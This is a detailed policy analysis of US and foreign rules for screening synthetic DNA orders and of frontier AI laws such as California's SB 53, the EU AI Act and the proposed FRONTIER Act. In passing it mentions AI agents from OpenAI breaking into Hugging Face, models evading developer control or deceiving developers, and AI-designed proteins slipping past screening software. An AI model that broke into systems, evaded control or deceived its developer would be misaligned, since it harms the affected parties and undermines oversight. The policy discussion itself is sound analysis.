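Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs synthetic DNA or RNA and usually has to order it from a company. The company sees the sequence and the customer's details before making anything, so it can refuse the order. For about twenty years, US suppliers screened such orders voluntarily. The White House policy of 5 November 2026 is the first to back screening with government tests and penalties, but it applies only to people who receive federal research money. Two bills in Congress aim to go further.

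### Why the DNA order is a good control point

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the idea of screening took hold after two demonstrations. In 2002, scientists in New York State reported making live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a natural virus to start from. One of them called it a warning that terrorists could do the same. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a very short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London, using an invented company name.

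Hopkins argues that synthesis is the key place to intercept misuse because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. A pathogen designed with AI can't infect anyone until it is made, so a law on DNA orders can hinder someone who tries to use the design, even if the law doesn't regulate the AI model. This is useful if the model's weights are already public.

Epstein and colleagues describe a group of scientists who consider screening largely performative, because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That is a fair point about people who work in those laboratories, but screening is mainly meant to stop people who don't. 王 reports a stronger objection from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who regards screening as necessary but only one measure among many, because there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.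 She would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. An employee with biological training then reviews any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order dangerous sequences. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group, the reviewer accepts the order, asks for more information about the customer or rejects it.

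Suppliers also check who the customer is. They compare names with government lists of people they may not sell to, and they look for warning signs such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job. For a dangerous sequence, the supplier must also confirm that the customer belongs to a real research institution and has a legitimate use for the sequence.

If doubts remain, US guidance tells the supplier to contact the nearest FBI office, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. The supplier then keeps a record of the order and the checks. The health department's first guidance told suppliers to keep these records for eight years because prosecutors have that long to bring certain charges over biological agents. With the records, an investigator who finds a suspicious sample years later may still be able to trace who bought the DNA.

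Published tests have found weaknesses in DNA screening. In 2024, researchers reported that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill orders that the researchers thought screening should stop. The IGSC called the test misleading because the suppliers knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft scientists showed that AI-designed proteins could evade some screening software. After a repair, the software missed 3% of the dangerous sequences.

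The repair suggests that AI need not defeat screening permanently, as long as someone keeps testing the software and its makers keep updating it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that many current protocols may need further patches because of what AI agents can now do. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has championed screening, and say they would give screening lower priority if it became much less robust.

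### From industry practice to a funding condition

DNA suppliers began screening orders partly because they expected regulation and wanted it to be sensible. The smallpox offence that Congress created in 2004 worried them because an order for something harmless, such as DNA from the related vaccine virus, might fall within its definition and implicate them in a felony. In 2006 seven companies formed a consortium to standardise their checks and lobby for clearer rules.

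Companies also disagreed about how much checking to pay for. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed fully automated screening of orders against a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper than having an expert examine each match. Critics said it would catch less, and the companies withdrew the proposal within a few months. That November the two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept the human reviewer.

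The US government issued its first guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. A working group had recommended voluntary guidance because officials could update it more easily than a statute and would not need to create a regulator. Officials first updated it thirteen years later. A 2015 review found that suppliers widely followed the guidance even though it was voluntary. It also noted that people with federal grants and contracts made up a very large share of US customers, so the government could put pressure on suppliers by telling those customers where to buy. An advisory board had recommended making this a condition of federal funding in 2006, but the White House did not adopt such a condition until 2024.

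The 2024 framework relied heavily on trust in suppliers, who attested to their own compliance and, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, could choose their own screening software. Two federal agencies were supposed to produce specifications and stress tests, but neither had done so when President Trump rescinded the order that called for this work in January 2025.

The framework's first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered the government to revise or replace it within 90 days. For the next 18 months, it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues treat the framework as rescinded, whereas ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, announced only that agencies would revise or replace it. In October 2026, Ram still described its second stage as an approaching deadline. Some researchers thought even the voluntary 2023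 guidance had lapsed.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition of federal research money | Condition of federal research money |
| Sequence length covered | 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) | 50 | 200, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 |
| Machines that print DNA in the laboratory | Not covered | Makers advised to check buyers and track use | Sales covered | The machine must also refuse unauthorised jobs |
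| Who checks that screening works | No government test | No government test | Suppliers vouch for themselves | A federal agency tests software and suppliers |
| How long suppliers keep records | 8 years | 3 years, or 8 if possible | 3 years | At least 8 years |

### What the November policy requires

The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, or NSTM-6, takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. From then on, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a certified supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must use screening software or a screening service that NIST, the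 federal standards agency, has verified.

NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. It will also test suppliers and screeners by simulating attempts to get past them. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting won't depend entirely on suppliers' willingness to inform on their customers.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the sequences. New machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and they may work offline only in limited conditions that NIST has verified.

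A university that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payments under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the federal government. That Act lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a laboratory employee who knew about forbidden purchases could have a financial reason to report them. Universities will probably respond by supervising purchases more closely. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the policy but expects it to create much more work for university biosafety officers.

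### Buyers and machines that the policy leaves out

A private company, or a person using their own money, can still buy DNA from a supplier that does not screen orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure does not measure the gap very well, because research statistics don't include someone planning an attack at home.

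The policy may still protect against some of these buyers indirectly, because a supplier that has to screen orders from universities might find it simpler to screen every order. Esvelt hopes that many will, but nothing requires them to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to take on the cost.

The policy's main benefit for benchtop machines will also come slowly, because the refusal requirement does not cover machines already in laboratories. Monrad and colleagues say that securing these machines is essential to their plan, but they know of nobody who works on it full-time.

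NIST's budget is a more immediate problem. A supplier can't qualify without a screener that NIST has verified, so a shortage of money or staff at the agency could delay the whole system. It has less than a year to write the standards, build the list and test the software.

A future president could also revise or withdraw the policy, as Trump did with its predecessor. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that such "policy whiplash" weakens the incentive to screen. A supplier is less likely to pay for software and staff if it expects the rule to disappear after the next election. ARI wants Congress to put the requirement into law and create a way to update the technical rules without passing another law.

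### Why 80% coverage is not enough

Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Suppose 80% do, and a buyer whom they would all refuse tries five suppliers at random. The chance that all five screen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the buyer has about a 67% chance of reaching at least one that does not. That chance would fall to about 23% if 95% of suppliers screened, and to about 5% if 99% did.

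A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one of them, so raising screening coverage from 80% to 99% would make little difference. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to combine with certification, because honest researchers need to know which suppliers are certified. A law requiring every supplier to screen would avoid this conflict, at least among the suppliers it could reach.

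These figures also assume that screening always works. Sentinel's other target is for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised the order, 72% would stop it, and the chance that all five suppliers stopped it would be 0.72⁵, or about 19%.

However, the calculation assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the buyer, who can try the next company. Suppose instead that each refusal is reported, and that each report has a one-in-four chance of leading the police to the buyer before the next order. On any attempt, the chance of reaching a supplier that doesn't screen is 20%, and the chance of being refused and then caught is 0.8 × 0.25, also 20%. A buyer who kept trying would have a 50% chance of finding such a supplier before being caught. Without the reports, a persistent buyer would succeed eventually.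 The duty to report could therefore matter about as much as the number of suppliers that screen, provided that the FBI follows up quickly.

Actual coverage is probably well below 80%. There are more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. Big companies commonly screened orders by 2024, so the share of DNA that is screened is likely much higher than the share of suppliers that screen. But a buyer trying to avoid screening needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, even a small one.

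### The two bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, in the United States to screen orders, whoever pays for them. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the bill also provides for audits and for adversarial tests, which try to get forbidden orders past a supplier.

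Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a newsletter article hostile to the bill, quotes its main provisions. The commerce secretary would decide which sequences count as dangerous after consulting other agencies, industry and researchers, and would have to give priority to sequences that could create pathogens "with pandemic potential". The regulations would replace voluntary federal guidelines. NSTM-6 is a funding condition, not a voluntary guideline, so Congress would need to clarify whether universities had to follow both NSTM-6 and the new regulations.

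Fines under S. 3741 could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. The threat of losing federal grants would deter a large university far more. But a funding condition would not deter a supplier whose customers have no federal money, and a fine of that size could be serious for a small company.

Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* also describes provisions of the bill that would not directly stop any orders: a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and a review of all federal powers over biosecurity. The government would then have to start closing the gaps the review found, as far as existing law allowed.

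The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and also has support from both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* gives its official title as "To improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce". The reference to commerce suggests its sponsors are relying on Congress's power to regulate business, which does not depend on whether a buyer has a federal grant. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to combine the two. The table compares the policy, the Senate bill and NTI's proposal for a combined law.

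| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 | NTI's combined bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | All suppliers selling to US customers | All suppliers, resellers and machine makers, for sales to US and foreign customers |
| Who writes the detailed rules | NIST and other executive agencies | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, within one year of enactment |
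| Who tests the screening | NIST | Auditors and testers under a federal scheme | NIST, including with AI-designed sequences |
| Updates | Review at least every four years | The commerce secretary can change the list of sequences | Review every two years |

The Senate referred S. 3741 to its commerce committee, and the House sent H.R. 10197 to its Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the defence bills, both will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

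Supporters tried to speed up legislation with an open letter on 3 June 2026 calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. According to GEN's *Open Letter*, the signatories included life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. Such broad support makes organised opposition less likely, but it leaves open details such as how short a sequence the law should cover and who should pay for the checks.

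Some states have tried to act first. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it after an industry group objected to having laws that differ from state to state. California passed a narrower law in 2022 that requires its state university system to write purchasing guidance. A 2026 California bill would apply to suppliers more generally. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, credits the state for acting but thinks buyers could easily get around state rules (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

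### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. It resembles the American guidance of 2023 and recommends that suppliers verify every customer, update customers' details every 18 months and keep records of dangerous sequences for at least three years. British research grants have no equivalent of the American funding condition, so a supplier that ignores the guidance mainly risks damage to its reputation.

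The European Commission proposed a much stricter law in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would require any business selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, and would also cover benchtop machines. National authorities would audit suppliers and could impose penalties of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $200 million, the maximum would be $10 million, more than thirteen times the maximum fine for an organisation in S. 3741. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

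New Zealand's government put a screening requirement into a broader bill on gene technology and left the details to regulators. The bill stalled in early 2026 over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, not over screening, so a separate screening bill might have done better.

These laws would also affect foreign suppliers that want to sell in the countries that pass them. Hopkins estimates that US customers buy perhaps 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so many foreign suppliers have a reason to meet American standards.

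### Who pays, and who benefits

Gronvall told KPBS (2019), a Californian public broadcaster, that synthetic DNA has become much cheaper, but paying staff to review suspicious matches has not. To use invented numbers, a $50 review adds 5% to the cost of a $1,000 order, but 50% if the price of the DNA falls to $100. Review costs are a bigger problem for shorter sequences, which are cheap and more likely to match a dangerous organism by chance.

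Many suppliers want regulation because screening costs them money. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and says screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A competitor that doesn't screen may win the sale. Under a universal law, every supplier would bear the cost, so those that already screen would stop losing business to those that don't.

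A law that suits established companies could still hurt smaller ones, a risk of capture that Hopkins raises. A large supplier can spread the salaries of its biosecurity staff over many thousands of orders, but a new company may have few orders and no biosecurity staff. Industry has also shaped the rules from the beginning. The 2010 guidance drew on existing company protocols, although some in the industry thought it set a lower standard than their own.

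Some of the extra cost is avoidable. Two groups already offer free screening software, and Hopkins argues that outside screening services would spare small suppliers from building their own systems. When the health department asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that one of the best ways to cut costs would be a government database showing which sequences were dangerous and why. NIST's list under the new policy could serve much of that purpose if the agency gets the money to maintain it. Small suppliers would still have to pay someone to call universities to confirm that customers work there.

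## Laws that bind the developers of advanced AI models

Laws could regulate the companies that train AI models to address threats that screening DNA orders can't stop, such as cyberattacks, or may not stop, such as a scientist who already has a pathogen. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws. They mostly require developers to write safety plans, disclose risks, report incidents or undergo audits. None requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a model, although the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw one afterwards.

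### California's vetoed bill and its successor

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

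Newsom then convened a group of experts. Their report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 was an attempt to write those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53.

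### What SB 53 makes a developer do

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. It excludes risks from information that people can already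 get elsewhere. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so the armed forces' lawful use of a model to select targets doesn't count.

Suppose a large developer's tests show that its new model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer must already have published a framework explaining how it assesses and handles such risks. By the day of release, it must also publish a summary of the assessment, though it may redact details to protect public safety or its trade secrets. It can then release the model without government approval.

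If a user later killed 60 people with the model's help, the company would have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If more people were in imminent danger, the company would have to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 would not make the company pay for the deaths, though the victims' families could still sue under other laws.

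If the police arrested the user before the attack, the company would probably not have to report the plot. Most of the statute's "critical safety incidents" require that someone has already suffered harm, which leaves out foiled plots. Reports of those plots could warn officials while there is still time to act. OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face either, because nobody was hurt, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

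The most restrictive part of SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model without a particular safeguard, releasing one without it breaks state law. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore reword a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, without breaking the law.

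The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The clause on fines names only large developers. A frontier developer with less revenue must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has left a worrying test result out of its summary, so enforcement may depend on employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. If such an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

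### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and made the law similar to California's.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
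|---|---|---|---|
| Models and developers covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | General-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with no casualty figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As in California |
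| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk summaries, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
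| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier model bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal proposal appeared in June 2026. The Illinois bill is closely related to the California and New York laws, but it also requires independent audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a company follows its own safety plan, which readers can't check from a published summary.

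For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 would be $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. A company that size is more likely to obey SB 53 to avoid bad publicity, or to avoid a violation that could be used against it in a lawsuit, than to avoid the fine.

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, is the only one of these laws that requires developers to reduce the risks they find, regardless of their own policies. The risks listed in its preamble include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is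 not risky enough for these rules, and the Commission can also apply them to a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

The EU AI Act doesn't define how much risk is too much. A 2025 code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so the company still makes the first decision. If the European Commission disagrees, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

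There has been little enforcement by which to judge these laws, and none of them appears to have led to a fine so far. The EU duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It has begun by requesting information from developers, and it can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. California's first official summary of reported incidents is due by January 2027 and will be anonymised.

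### Thresholds that age

All these laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate, and the amount of compute needed for a given ability falls as developers find better training methods. If training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take, after *t* years,

operations needed = 10²⁶ / *g*^*t*

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years. With a sixfold yearly improvement, it would take about 4.6 × 10²³. Both figures are far below the American threshold. The computation needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about two years at the slower rate, or about fifteen months at the faster one.

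Nobody knows the rate precisely. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If it halved every 14 months, the model in the example would still need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after three years, so EU law would still presume it to be risky. These estimates are based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a model to help with a weapon may fall at a different rate.

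Developers can also get more ability from less training in other ways. They can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, and SB 53 doesn't count that computing. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers. SB 53 counts training and fine-tuning but doesn't mention the computing that produced those answers.

The best defence of a compute threshold is that a dangerous ability will probably appear first in one of the largest models, whose developer the law covers. Officials could then learn of it from the developer's tests and reports before smaller companies catch up. This warning helps only if lawmakers use the time to extend the rules. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

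High compute thresholds don't work for biological design tools, which can be dangerous without being large. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Lowering that threshold would not bring ESM3 under the law, which covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

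A revenue test isn't affected by gains in training efficiency and is easy to check from a company's accounts. But it measures a company's sales rather than its model's abilities, so a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a dangerous model without counting as a "large" developer. A test based on spending would cover more of these laboratories, but one based on the cost of computing would become outdated much as a compute threshold does, because the same training run gets cheaper over time.

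A capability test would measure directly whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and it could cover small biological models too. However, a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and one that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to test carelessly. SB 53 directs California's technology department to prefer definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, and capability tests do badly on both counts. It seems better to use compute or spending to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide what safeguards the developer needs.

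### After the weights are public

A developer that has published a model's weights can still write reports and pay fines, but it can't add a safeguard to the copies other people hold. A Commission order to withdraw an open-weight model could remove it from the developer's website while leaving those copies in use.

SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as a form of deployment, so the developer must finish its risk summary by the time it publishes them. But the law does not require the developer to test whether users could remove the model's safeguards. This is a serious omission for weapons risk, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in the company's tests may answer it after someone else retrains it. That person would be hard to find and would fall outside the law's main duties, which cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

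### Attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state law. Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws have so far failed to get such a statute through Congress. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), a second attempt, attached to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, also failed.

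The president then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The second restriction could prevent a state from holding a company responsible when a customer used its model to make a weapon.

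Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures over the past year was a statute. But political pressure can still stop state legislation without a court ruling. In February the White House told a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill much like California's. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

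In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to undergo audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that both the freeze and the audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The next month Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

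### The FRONTIER Act

This bill would create a national version of the state laws and add outside inspectors and a power to stop a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers. Everyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. Developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those that had spent $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which could access unredacted records at any time.

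The bill's list of reportable incidents is broader than California's. It includes any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued.

The inspectors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected harm from catastrophes. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and had a 1% chance of enabling an attack that cost $1 trillion. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model could pass. Someone who thinks no company should impose a 1% risk of such an attack would want a fixed limit on risk instead. The probabilities would also be guesses, and the developer would be paying the inspector who had to accept or reject them.

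An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a final one. The developer could ask for a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The power to suspend a model would be the strongest power over frontier models in any American statute, but it would depend on one official, because the bill would bar any other federal official from restricting a model on these grounds.

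The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but gives it no stated power to lower it. This rule is badly suited to a threshold that becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. The department would have to consider efficiency improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The rule protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

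As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws. States would lose the power to set stricter rules in these areas, but the federal law would carry stronger sanctions than their own.

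Trahan changed this on 19 November 2026 with a revised outline that makes the federal rules a floor, so states could keep only laws that protect people better. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

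According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. Like the DNA screening bills, the FRONTIER Act will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. They will also lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

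### Other federal bills

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closest to a licence for releasing a model. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, so that it could check whether they helped with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A dangerous model could therefore be released if the agency had too few staff to finish the review in time. Trump's executive order of 2 June instead sets up a voluntary system for giving the government access to models, and expressly does not authorise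 mandatory licensing.

The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. A developer can't shut down other people's copies of a model once its weights are published, so the bill could effectively ban open release of the systems it covers. But it covers a system offered to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this threshold excludes models that a company gives away and any model in its first year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that incident.

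OpenAI has endorsed three other bills that it says will help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* names them as the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. The "web of biological data" comes from a congressional commission that proposed in 2025 a single place where researchers could find high-quality data. The title of the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act suggests standards that would make such data easier for AI to use. Neither idea would stop a developer from training or releasing a model, and the title of the Scale Biology Act also suggests growth rather than restriction. Better data could help scientists detect outbreaks or design vaccines, but it could also improve the design tools that people worry about. A central data system would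 reduce the risk only if it controlled who could obtain the most dangerous data. OpenAI has also backed a requirement in the FRONTIER Act for independent evaluators inside leading companies, which would restrict developers more than the three data bills.

### Paperwork, cost and a patchwork of laws

A developer can comply with much of SB 53 by filing documents on time and still release a dangerous model. But the law also requires a company to keep its published promises or disclose that it is changing them. California's legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. The law therefore changes little for a company that was already careful. It matters more for one that would otherwise quietly drop a safeguard when a competitor got ahead, though a fine of $1 million might not deter it.

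The cost objection is weaker, because the main duties fall on companies with very large revenues. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate concerns state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 of them in 2025, so it is weak evidence about the cost of three laws on frontier models. A mandatory review before release would burden developers more, because a 60-day delay could give a foreign competitor time to catch up.

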